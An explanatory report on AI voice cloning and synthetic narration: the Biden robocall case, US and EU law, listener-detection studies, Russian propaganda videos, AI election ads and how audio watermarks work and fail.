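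In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer argued the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

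The jury didn't have to explain its verdict, so nobody can be sure which arguments persuaded it. The argument about the name should concern anyone drafting a law on voice cloning, because listeners can recognize a good clone without hearing a name, and a law that depends on somebody claiming one could fail to cover it.

A federal magistrate judge sided with the voters in their civil suit against Kramer. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that an acquittal doesn't prevent a civil judgment, which requires less proof. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state election laws. The judge recommended tripling the sum to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters could recover damages even though they had voted, because the law also forbids attempts to intimidate or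 coerce voters.

Kramer never appeared in the case, so the court accepted the voters' factual allegations as true without a trial. After the final order in November 2025, he said he would not pay the voters, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine. The companies, which have businesses to protect, were easier to hold to account than Kramer, who planned the calls.

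### What the FCC's ruling changed

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which prohibits most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), covers both cloned voices and voices that aren't copied from a real person. Callers must also state who is responsible for the message and, if it contains advertising, offer a way to opt out.

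The FCC's ruling matters less for calls like Kramer's than for AI systems that hold a live conversation. Kramer's message was a recording, and the law already covered recordings, whether a person or a computer had produced the voice. A company might have argued that a live AI system was equivalent to a human agent and therefore exempt, but the FCC rejected that argument before any company could rely on it.

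The law also leaves much uncovered. It requires consent only from the person who answers the phone, so a company whose customers have agreed to automated calls can call them in a cloned voice without breaking this law, even if the voice's owner never agreed. The owner would have to rely on laws like those in Greene's case.

Political campaigns also have an exemption that lets them make up to three prerecorded calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent, provided they identify themselves. The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the ruling but warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that it was not enough to protect elections.

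The ruling also doesn't require callers to say that a voice is synthetic. The FCC was working on further AI rules when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, but Ramer reported that by June 2025 it was showing signs of moving towards looser regulation. That month the Supreme Court decided that federal trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the robocall law. This makes the ruling less secure, though judges may well agree with it, since a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice in similar terms.

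The act covers telephone calls, so it is poorly suited to voice messages sent through an app. It also does little to stop criminals who are already committing fraud from another country and are unlikely to be deterred by a consent rule.

### Rubio's voice, and the voices of relatives

In the best-known impersonation of 2025, somebody opened an account in mid-June on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable of 3 July, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them. The cable suggested that the aim was to gain access to information or accounts. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

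The Rubio impostor targeted a handful of people, some of whom had probably met Rubio, whereas Kramer had sent one message to thousands of strangers. The FBI had already warned in May 2025 about AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior American officials, and in December it said that this activity went back to 2023.

These cases are not equally well established:

| Call | Evidence that the voice was a clone | Status |
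|---|---|---|
| Biden, January 2024 | Carpenter's admission, emails with the audio files, analysis of the recording | Confirmed |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff, spring 2025 | People who took the calls thought the voice sounded like hers | Suspected |
| Rubio, June 2025 | The State Department's assessment, without public release of the audio | Officially attributed to AI |
| Sharon Brightwell's daughter, July 2025 | Brightwell recognised the voice | Suspected |

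Brightwell, who lives in Florida, got a call from someone who sounded to her like her daughter, sobbing that she had caused a car accident. Brightwell handed over $15,000 in cash, but her daughter was fine. Brightwell is sure that the voice was her daughter's. It may have been a clone, but her certainty does not prove that it was.

Criminals were impersonating distressed relatives long before voice cloning became easy. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme that allegedly took $21 million from elderly people by having callers pose as grandchildren in trouble. The prosecutors' account didn't depend on voice cloning. A frightened grandparent who hears crying on a bad line may mistake a stranger's voice for a grandchild's.

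Officials have sometimes treated suspected voice cloning as confirmed. In a statement attached to the February 2024 ruling, FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks listed fake kidnapping calls among real attacks that used voice cloning. One of the news stories he cited had a more careful headline, which reported only that a mother "believes" scammers cloned her daughter's voice. People can also wrongly dismiss a real clone, because few victims record a call from a sobbing relative and experts usually have nothing to examine.

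Official figures don't show how much money people lose to voice cloning. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime. Most of the AI total came from investment fraud, and it includes fake videos, images and text as well as voices. It also depends on victims knowing whether the criminals used AI, and some will have mistaken a good human actor for AI or never suspected AI at all.

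### How well people recognise a clone

Barrington and colleagues tested whether other listeners would do better than Brightwell. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the service Carpenter had used, and recruited 604 listeners for two experiments.

In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether both had the same speaker. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were synthetic. The typical (median) listener said "same" every time when both clips were real and came from one person, and in 83% of pairs when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person. The figure was only 11% for two real speakers with similar voices, so people weren't simply saying "same" to everything.

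The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and knew that it might be artificial. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If fake calls are rare, a person screening calls by ear with those percentages would mostly hang up on real relatives. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 calls that seem to come from relatives are fake (an invented number). The listener would flag about 6 of the fakes, but also about 323 of the 990 real calls. A call that sounded fake would have less than a 2% chance of being fake.

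Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared clones with designed voices. They ran three experiments with 50 British listeners in each, using 40 human speakers, clones of those speakers made from about four minutes of speech, and 40 voices from ElevenLabs' voice design tool. Each voice read one sentence. The table shows how often listeners judged a voice to be human:

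| Voices in the experiment | Human voices | Clones | Designed voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and designed | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could usually tell a designed voice from a human one, but they judged clones to be human about as often as they did real human voices. They also doubted the same human recordings more when clones were the only alternative.

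Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip and chose human recordings without hesitations. This made the clones harder to distinguish from the real speakers, whose recordings lost some of the signs that might have identified them as human. The researchers wanted to avoid obvious flaws, but the resulting clips are closer to a polished advertisement than to a phone call.

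Practice doesn't seem to help much, at least not quickly. In Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, 30 Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new sentences. The clones came from a free, downloadable model. The researchers measured how well people told them apart with

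*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where *H* is the share of clones that a listener correctly called AI, *F* is the share of human sentences that the listener wrongly called AI, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A listener who calls 60% of the clones and 50% of the human sentences AI has a *d*′ of 0.25, and pure guessing gives 0.

For the better clones, average *d*′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34, a difference small enough to be chance. With those scores, a listener with no bias towards either answer would be right 57% of the time instead of 55%. Recordings of the listeners' brain activity did show different responses to human and synthetic speech after the training, but not before it. Yang and colleagues hope that better training could turn this into a usable skill, but for now a person on the phone has to rely on conscious judgement, which barely improved.

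All three studies used strangers' voices. Parents might notice a wrong rhythm in a clone of their daughter's familiar voice, or an expression she never uses. But the listeners in the studies were calm and attentive and had nothing at stake.

### Distress, call-backs and passwords

A model can now produce a distressed voice from a calm sample. The distress gives the listener a reason to excuse anything that sounds wrong, and makes stopping to check feel heartless. If the supposed relative needs money within the hour, there also seems to be no time to call anyone else.

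No one knows how much the tone adds to the pressure of these calls. The experiments on persuasive voices covered earlier tested shopping, advice and donations, and it would be unethical to make people believe their child was in danger to measure the effect. Much of the pressure may come from the words. Kramer's fake Biden didn't sob or shout, for example, and the message's urgency came from a deadline two days away.

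Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of length and spontaneity. A longer conversation also gives a fraudster more time to apply pressure.

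Hanging up and calling back is a better check because it doesn't depend on recognizing a fake voice. It worked in New Hampshire only because Kramer had displayed a real person's number. People who called it reached Sullivan, who knew nothing about the robocall, and the hoax began to unravel within minutes. A fraudster who displays their own number can answer the return call, so the person checking should use a number they already have. For a foreign minister with a voicemail supposedly from Rubio, that would mean calling the State Department through the usual channels.

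A call-back can fail because the relative may not pick up. They may only be at work or asleep, but the unanswered call can seem to confirm the story. Calling another family member is a sensible next step, particularly if the original caller has asked for secrecy.

The FBI also recommends agreeing on a secret word with close relatives. A voice clone can imitate how a daughter speaks, but the person using it doesn't know the word she and her parents chose. The word should not be something that anyone could find online, such as a pet's name. Someone in a real emergency might well forget it, so relatives who hear a wrong answer should call back rather than refuse to help.

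Neither precaution requires the listener to judge whether the voice is synthetic, so both also work against human impostors and will keep working as clones improve. However, a password doesn't help voters, because they haven't agreed on one with the president. A voter who gets a surprising call about an election can phone the local election office, whose staff will know whether voting on Tuesday prevents someone from voting in November.

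## Operation Undercut and election advertisements: synthetic narrators in political video

A propagandist can mislead voters without imitating anyone. From at least December 2023, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under US sanctions, used hundreds of social media accounts to post short videos, many narrated by synthetic voices, that attacked Western support for Ukraine. The cybersecurity company Recorded Future named the campaign Operation Undercut. Its report on the campaign, *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024), mentions no attempt to clone a real person's voice.

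Recorded Future is almost certain that the agency was responsible. Some of the accounts posted cartoons with the same style and fonts as cartoons in files leaked from the agency. They also stopped posting on Russian holidays. Recorded Future also cites the posting hours, 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. GMT, but these are weaker evidence than it suggests because they correspond to noon to 10 p.m. in Moscow. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) names the agency as one of at least three sanctioned Russian companies behind the campaign.

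### How the agency made its videos

According to the leaked files, the agency's staff monitor Western news for divisions they can exploit, plan a message, turn it into content, post it and measure the response. Many Undercut videos cite real Western news articles but take a quote or fact out of context. A narrator reads the script over pictures.

The editing was sometimes careless. One video questioning the value of American tanks in Ukraine used a screen recording of a YouTube video that still showed the advertisement before it and the recording software's controls.

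The synthetic narrators spoke Russian, English, German, Polish, French and Turkish, and the message varied with the audience. Videos accusing at least 13 Ukrainian officials of buying luxury villas with public money and foreign aid were mostly in French and German, presumably because French and German taxpayers help fund that aid. Polish viewers heard that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was a "puppet" of the German government. Other videos suggested that American aid depended on the 2024 election.

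In a sample of 400 accounts, Recorded Future found 1,190 videos but only 233 different transcripts, so the agency used each script about five times on average.

To identify the source of the voices, the researchers ran clips through ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier, a public tool that estimates whether the company's software produced a recording. Odessa Journal reports that they got a match, which points to ElevenLabs as the provider. A negative result would have revealed little, because speech from a competitor's model should also come back negative. Recorded Future names only ElevenLabs but thinks the agency probably used several commercial services.

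### What a synthetic narrator adds

Some of the videos had human narrators, who usually had a noticeable Russian accent in English. The synthetic voices had no foreign accent, according to Odessa Journal, which made them better suited to videos posing as local commentary.

The amount of speech needed probably mattered less. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the 233 scripts took a minute to read, the sample contained less than four hours of speech, which one person could record in a week or two. The agency would have had more trouble finding native speakers of German, French, Polish and Turkish who would read its scripts without telling a journalist. A speech model provides all of these voices through one account and can produce a new version within minutes when the news changes.

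Synthetic narration is also cheap, but narration was only a small part of the agency's costs. The agency still needed writers, video editors and people to run the accounts.

The campaign also posted images with screenshots and logos from outlets such as *Le Monde*, Politico and CNN, and a calm newsreader's voice could add to the impression that its material came from a news outlet. Zhang and colleagues' small study, described above, gives some reason to think an authoritative voice can sway people on unfamiliar questions. But Recorded Future doesn't say which voices or styles the agency selected, and nobody has compared how viewers respond to an Undercut script in different tones.

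### Output without an audience

Almost nobody responded to the videos. Recorded Future put the campaign in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an influence operation spreads, because it appeared on several platforms without attracting much of an audience. On 9gag, a site for jokes and memes, the accounts upvoted and commented on each other's posts. Many real users recognised the accounts as fake and linked to Russia, so a native accent in the narration didn't help much.

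Recorded Future concludes from low engagement that the effect on public opinion was very likely minimal. It didn't survey viewers, and some may have watched without reacting. The inference is still sensible, since a video that few people see can't change many minds. Recorded Future also sells intelligence about such campaigns, so it has no obvious commercial reason to play them down.

The campaign nevertheless continued, and was among the operations that targeted Moldova's president before the country's parliamentary election in September 2025. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* judged that these operations were unlikely to have had any substantial success in shaping opinion. Staff who report to a client on how much they publish may have reason to continue even without an audience.

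Other Russian campaigns have been more successful. According to Recorded Future (2025), CopyCop, a network of websites, regularly gets high engagement with help from pro-Russian influencers. A video from Operation Overload that disparaged the US foreign aid agency, USAID, also went viral. Undercut had fluent narrators but apparently had nobody with an audience to share its videos, and a better speech model wouldn't have changed that.

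### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns also used AI in 2026, mostly lawfully and with far larger audiences. Sponsors spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements for the November midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Poynter, as cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

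The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published several counts as the campaign went on. The first is in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the second in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports the third:

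| Published | Advertisements | Spending | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| 15 October | 220 | more than $137 million | more than 70% |

The spending covers showing the advertisements, not making them. An advertisement with one AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage therefore adds more to the total than a deepfake if its sponsor paid more to show it. The sums are also modest for American elections. In the two weeks to 11 October alone, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races, based on the party totals in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

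Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending in the October count. Deck puts the Republican share of advertisements at 90% for the whole campaign, though this is closer to the earlier shares of spending. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, attributes the imbalance to Republicans' more favourable view of AI.

Disclosure may not have declined as much as the table suggests. The May count relied mostly on news reports and on searches for AI disclaimers, which find advertisements that have them. By September, the project's staff were also looking for AI-generated pictures, so they could find more sponsors who had disclosed nothing. The real share without a disclaimer is probably higher than any of these figures, because undisclosed AI is harder to find.

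### Counting narrators

None of these counts shows how many advertisements had a synthetic narrator. The Wesleyan researchers looked for AI-generated pictures and for deepfakes, videos in which somebody appears to do or say something they didn't. They would probably miss a good synthetic voice over ordinary footage unless the sponsor disclosed it or a journalist reported it. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* mentions "weird voice-overs" among the signs of AI, but that sign only helps identify poor synthetic narration.

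Platforms' own records are of limited help in finding political ads that use AI. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* describes how researchers at New York University searched the advertising archives of Meta and Google by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created". They couldn't filter for these ads because the data they exported left out the AI labels.

An account of what is false in a political video has to consider the words, the voice and the pictures separately:

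| Video | Words | Voice | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas | Invented speech about God and gender | Presented as that of his opponent, James Talarico | AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon |
| Advertisement by the National Republican Senatorial Committee | Talarico's real social media posts | Presented as Talarico's | AI-generated Talarico |
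| Typical Undercut video | Real news taken out of context | Narrator who isn't presented as anyone in particular | Often footage or articles from other sources |

Talarico wrote the posts used in the second advertisement, which PolitiFact reported on, but whoever made the video decided how he would appear to say them. A smug or angry tone could change how viewers understand a post even if its wording stays the same.

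A synthetic narrator misleads viewers less if it doesn't imitate a real person. Actors have read ominous attack advertisements for decades, and few viewers assume that the actor believes the script. American political advertisers also generally have to disclose who paid for their advertisements, whereas Undercut hid its sponsor. The features that made synthetic narrators useful to the Social Design Agency could also let a school board candidate who can't afford actors address voters in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, and those voters would be better informed.

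This is also why a missing disclaimer isn't necessarily illegal. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with laws on AI-generated media in political advertising as of June 2026. The most common kind requires a label on deepfakes. No federal law requires a disclaimer. A synthetic voice reading over real footage doesn't depict anyone, so it may well fall outside a deepfake law, although the European labelling duty covers synthetic audio more generally.

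### What the advertisements did to voters

There is as little evidence about how the American advertisements affected voters as there is for Undercut, but for a different reason. Many people saw the advertisements, but the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the message and the money behind it. Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) reported in September that it was unclear whether the advertisements would bring out voters. Political strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that AI-generated videos can be persuasive and save time and money. But FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such advertisements can backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI.

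Ridout worries that voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise that AI made the advertisement. Other voters may decide that they can't believe anything. Both are reasonable concerns about fabricated speeches by real candidates, but we learn little about narrators from either.

A backlash against AI also requires viewers to realize that a synthetic narrator isn't a human actor. In Fan and Liu's experiment, described earlier, people trusted a speaker much less when they believed the voice was AI-generated. A campaign that discloses its synthetic narrator may therefore lose trust that an opponent keeps by not disclosing its own. A disclosure rule that applies to both would at least remove that advantage.

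### What providers can do

Consent checks don't prevent this misuse, because a customer who picks a ready-made voice or designs a new one isn't asking to copy anyone's voice. They would be more relevant to Operation Overload, which ISD's *Stolen voices* describes as using AI to clone experts' voices. Similarly, a block on politicians' voices could have stopped the cloned Biden call but not an Undercut narration, which doesn't use a politician's voice.

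Ready-made voices can still harm the actors who recorded them. An actor who licensed their voice for general narration might hear it accusing a Ukrainian minister of theft, much as Paul Lehrman heard his in a video about the war. A provider could let actors exclude political scripts from their licence, but would then have to recognise such scripts.

Text-to-speech providers would have difficulty screening out propaganda scripts because many of them look like ordinary news. One Undercut video described American aid as "highly uncertain owing to the coming US presidential election". A public broadcaster could say the same, and a filter strict enough to reject that sentence would also reject much journalism. The accusations about villas are easier to flag, but reporters who investigate corruption write similar sentences. A provider that sees only the script can't check the evidence behind it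 or know which account will post the video.

A provider can also prohibit a whole category of use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. With such a rule, the provider does not have to judge whether each claim is fair, and it has grounds to close an account. However, the rule also excludes the school board candidate, who is more likely to read and obey it than the Social Design Agency is. A narrower rule could allow campaigns that identify themselves and disclose the synthetic voice, while prohibiting hidden sponsors and false news reports. It would require more work from the provider but would match the harm more closely.

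Closing accounts does hinder an operation somewhat. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to write and translate comments, some of which it posted on 9gag. The users had connected through proxy services, which hide a user's location, so blocking visitors from Russia would not have been enough. Recorded Future considers the 9gag activity part of Undercut. Most of the 9gag accounts it later found dated from 12 June, two weeks after OpenAI's report. The timing suggests that the agency quickly replaced what it had lost, though it doesn't prove that the report was the reason.

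An operator can also run its own models instead of depending on a provider. CopyCop runs text models based on Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 on its own machines, so no company can close its account. Undercut could do the same with a downloadable speech model, though the voices might be weaker in some languages and the extra work might put off a less determined group.

Limiting how much speech a customer can generate would not have helped much, because four hours of narration is less than a single audiobook. Tracing is more promising. A provider that keeps records of the audio it generates could match a suspicious clip to the customer who made it, much as investigators used phone records to trace the fake Biden call to Steve Kramer. It could then check the customer's other narrations and find, for example, Polish and Turkish versions that researchers hadn't yet discovered. If it shared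 the transcripts with social media companies, they could search for every account that had posted the same script.

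## The European duty to mark synthetic audio, and how watermarks meet it

A provider that keeps copies of its audio can recognise its own clips, but listeners and other companies can't search those copies. If the audio itself carries a mark, anyone with the right software can check it. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required such marks since 2 August 2026. The same article requires organisations that publish deepfakes to tell their audience that the content is artificial.

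### Marking and disclosure

The Act divides these duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. It must mark synthetic audio, pictures, video and text so that software can detect them. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. It must disclose a deepfake by the time someone first hears or sees it. An inaudible mark isn't enough, because the audience shouldn't need special software to learn that it's a deepfake.

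The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Providers don't have to mark standard editing, changes that leave the substance of a recording intact, or output that the law authorises for fighting crime. Removing noise and slightly changing the playback speed count as minor changes, but anything that affects the "meaning, style or intent" of a recording does not. So the provider of software that makes a real person's calm recording sound panicked would presumably have to mark the result, even if every word stayed the same.

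The guidelines also exempt assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own words into speech, including speech in a customised synthetic voice. Someone who has lost their voice can therefore talk through a voice clone without software marking each remark as artificial.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI but delayed the marking duty only briefly. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Gemini 3.8 and Eleven v4 came out in September, too late to qualify. The older gpt-4o-mini-tts did qualify, but OpenAI now has to mark its output for the five weeks before it shuts the model down. Nobody has to mark audio generated before 2 August.

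Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them about a suspected violation.

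### When a narrator is a deepfake

Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated audio, video or imagery that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if its publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

The European Commission interprets "existing" in the definition of a deepfake to include people who could plausibly exist, so a voice designed from a description can be a deepfake even if it is nobody's real voice. Under the Commission's guidelines, cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discussing the news are a deepfake, but a replicated voice for a fictional character in an audiobook is not, as long as nobody is deceived about who is narrating.

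Much narration falls between these examples, such as an explainer video read by a ready-made voice. Such narration can mislead, because the guidelines treat the involvement of real human beings as part of authenticity, and listeners often mistake synthetic voices for human ones. Under the guidelines, deployers should also consider children, elderly people and others who may be easier to mislead. A publisher could argue that an anonymous narrator resembles no existing person and that viewers care only whether the facts are right. The Commission's interpretation suits the law's purpose but stretches the word "existing", and a court might not accept it. Until a court rules, a publisher who expects listeners to assume that the narrator is human would be wise to disclose that the voice is synthetic.

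Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil them. This lighter rule doesn't cover news, even when the news is presented creatively.

Under a separate rule, publishers must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or safety, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI-written flood warning needs no label as text if an official has reviewed it and takes that responsibility. If a clone of a familiar presenter's voice then reads the warning aloud, the broadcaster still has to disclose that the voice is AI-generated, because the exception for human review doesn't extend to deepfakes.

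The Act applies to deployers outside the EU who direct their output at people inside it. In principle, the Social Design Agency would have to label any deepfakes it aimed at French and German viewers, though it is very unlikely to comply. A private person who clones a politician's voice for fun and posts it on social media has no duty under Article 50 to disclose it, because the Act exempts purely personal use. National laws may still apply.

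### Who owes what in a media pipeline

Suppose a broadcaster uses a start-up's app to make a flood video. The app sends the script to a speech company, adds AI-generated pictures and exports the result. Under the guidelines, the duties would probably fall as follows:

| Who | Role under Article 50 | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Speech company | Provider | Mark the speech and make a detector available |
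| Start-up selling the app under its own name | Provider | Make sure the synthetic sound and pictures in the exported video are both marked |
| Broadcaster | Deployer | Tell viewers about any deepfake |
| The broadcaster's freelance editor | Not a separate deployer | None of their own |
| Video site that only hosts the result | Neither | Encouraged to preserve marks and labels |

The start-up can rely on the speech company's mark, but it has to be able to show that this is enough. If the app's audio processing destroys the mark, the start-up can't simply blame its supplier. Marking only the pictures wouldn't be enough either.

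If the broadcaster instead writes a small program that calls the speech company's system directly, it probably remains only a deployer, because it is using that system without modifying it. If the broadcaster retrains the speech model and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes a provider too. Between these cases, the more a broadcaster builds for itself, the harder it is to say which role it has.

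Synthetic narration must still be marked when it is combined with real interviews and hand-drawn maps. In closed production workflows, such as film or advertising, only the final output needs a mark, so a rejected take that never leaves the studio can go unmarked. But a speech company can't know which take the studio will publish, so marking every take is safer.

Article 50 doesn't itself require the broadcaster to keep the speech company's mark intact. The broadcaster could export the narration through software that strips the metadata and still meet its own duty with a clear announcement. If somebody later cut out the announcement and reposted the clip, listeners would have neither the mark nor the announcement.

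### The code of practice

The law doesn't require a specific marking technique. Independent experts therefore drew up a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June and later judged adequate for demonstrating compliance. Companies that don't sign the code can use other methods, but they have to show that these work.

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), which compares the Act, the guidelines and the code, providers that sign the code must mark audio that will circulate online with both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark in the sound itself. Signatories must generally also offer a free detector, and by 2 February 2027 they need a way for different companies' detectors to work together. Without this, a journalist with a suspicious clip would have to try each company's detector in turn.

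Publishers that sign the code have to begin an audio deepfake with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language. In long or live audio they must repeat it at regular intervals and after interruptions, which makes sense for radio, where many people tune in halfway through. If there is a screen, they must also add a visual label. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that the code encourages providers to build an optional label into their software, which would let a pipeline add the disclaimer automatically.

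By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, 103 of them the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the voice company Resemble AI. ElevenLabs isn't on the list, although *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names it among the companies Google has worked with on transparency. The duty to mark applies whether or not a company signs, so ElevenLabs's absence doesn't mean it is breaking the law.

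### How a watermark gets into the sound

AudioSeal, a watermark that researchers at Meta published in 2024, uses two neural networks trained together. The first, called the embedder, takes the waveform *x* and generates a faint signal δ of the same length. Adding them gives the marked audio:

*x*′ = *x* + δ

The second network, the detector, scores each sample of a recording from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to carry the mark. Software can average these scores over a clip and compare the average with a threshold.

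During training, the developers altered the marked audio before the detector received it, for example by compressing it or adding noise. They penalised the networks when the detector made a mistake and when the mark was likely to be audible. In outline, training reduces

*L* = *L*(detection) + λ*L*(audibility)

where λ sets how much inaudibility matters. A stronger signal is easier to detect but also easier to hear. The embedder learns to hide more of it where the speech is loud, because loud sounds mask quiet ones.

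AudioSeal scores each sample of the audio separately, so it can show which seconds are synthetic. This is useful when a documentary alternates between a synthetic narrator and real witnesses. The mark can also carry 16 bits, enough for 65,536 values, so a company could record which version of its model produced the speech.

An older and simpler design shows why short clips are difficult. The embedder adds a secret sequence *w* of +1s and −1s, scaled down to a tiny size ε. The detector multiplies the recording by the same sequence and takes the average over all *n* samples:

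*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *x*′ₜ*w*ₜ = ε + (1/*n*) Σ *x*ₜ*w*ₜ

The mark contributes ε however long the clip is. The second term is noise from the speech. Its typical size is σ/√*n*, where σ is the speech's typical amplitude, so quadrupling the length of the clip halves the noise.

Suppose that σ is 0.1, ε is 0.001 and the recording has 16,000 samples a second. Set the threshold at three times the typical noise, which an unmarked clip would exceed about once in 740 tries. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from them:

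| Clip | Marked clips detected |
|---|---|
| 1 second of speech | 4% |
| 10 seconds of speech | 84% |
| 10 seconds, with music at half the amplitude of the speech | 72% |
| 10 seconds, with music at the same amplitude | 43% |
| 30 seconds, with music at the same amplitude | 97% |

Music makes the watermark harder to detect because it adds noise without strengthening the mark. A trained system like AudioSeal does far better on short clips, but it also has less usable signal when a clip is brief or the music is loud.

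### Compression, phone lines and deliberate damage

Narration is usually processed before it reaches listeners. MP3 compression can damage a watermark because it discards details that people are unlikely to hear, and an inaudible watermark relies on such details. Training the watermarking model on compressed audio largely solves this problem. In the developers' tests, AudioSeal's detector recognised almost all marked clips after MP3 compression but did much worse after one ordinary type of filtering. An average over many kinds of processing can therefore obscure a serious weakness to one of them.

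Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, so they remove any part of a watermark outside that range. A call may also pass through several rounds of compression. A good result on MP3 files is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive a robocall.

Someone trying to remove a watermark can damage it more than ordinary processing does. People can also forge marks, which could make a genuine recording look synthetic. Free detectors, which the code requires, help journalists check a clip but also let an attacker find out whether tampering has worked. If a model is published for download, whoever runs it may be able to switch the watermark off.

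### False alarms when most audio is genuine

As with people screening calls by ear, a detector can produce many false accusations when most recordings are genuine, even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose a podcast site receives 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. The table uses invented rates for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Marked clips found | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
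|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98%, or 980 | 1%, or 990 | 50% |
| Medium | 95%, or 950 | 0.1%, or 99 | 91% |
| Strict | 90%, or 900 | 0.01%, or about 10 | 99% |

At the lenient threshold, half of the flagged podcasters posted genuine clips, even though the detector wrongly flags only one genuine clip in 100. The strict threshold is better for a site that labels clips automatically, because it wrongly flags 980 fewer genuine clips, although it misses 80 more synthetic ones.

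Long recordings need even more care because false alarms add up. If software checks a genuine hour-long interview one second at a time with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will wrongly flag three or four seconds on average. A politician who said something embarrassing in one of those seconds could then claim the remark was synthetic. The software should require several marked seconds in a row before it reports anything.

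Not finding a mark proves much less than finding one. The speech may be human, it may come from a model that doesn't mark its output, or it may have lost its mark in processing. A detector should therefore report "no watermark found" rather than "human".

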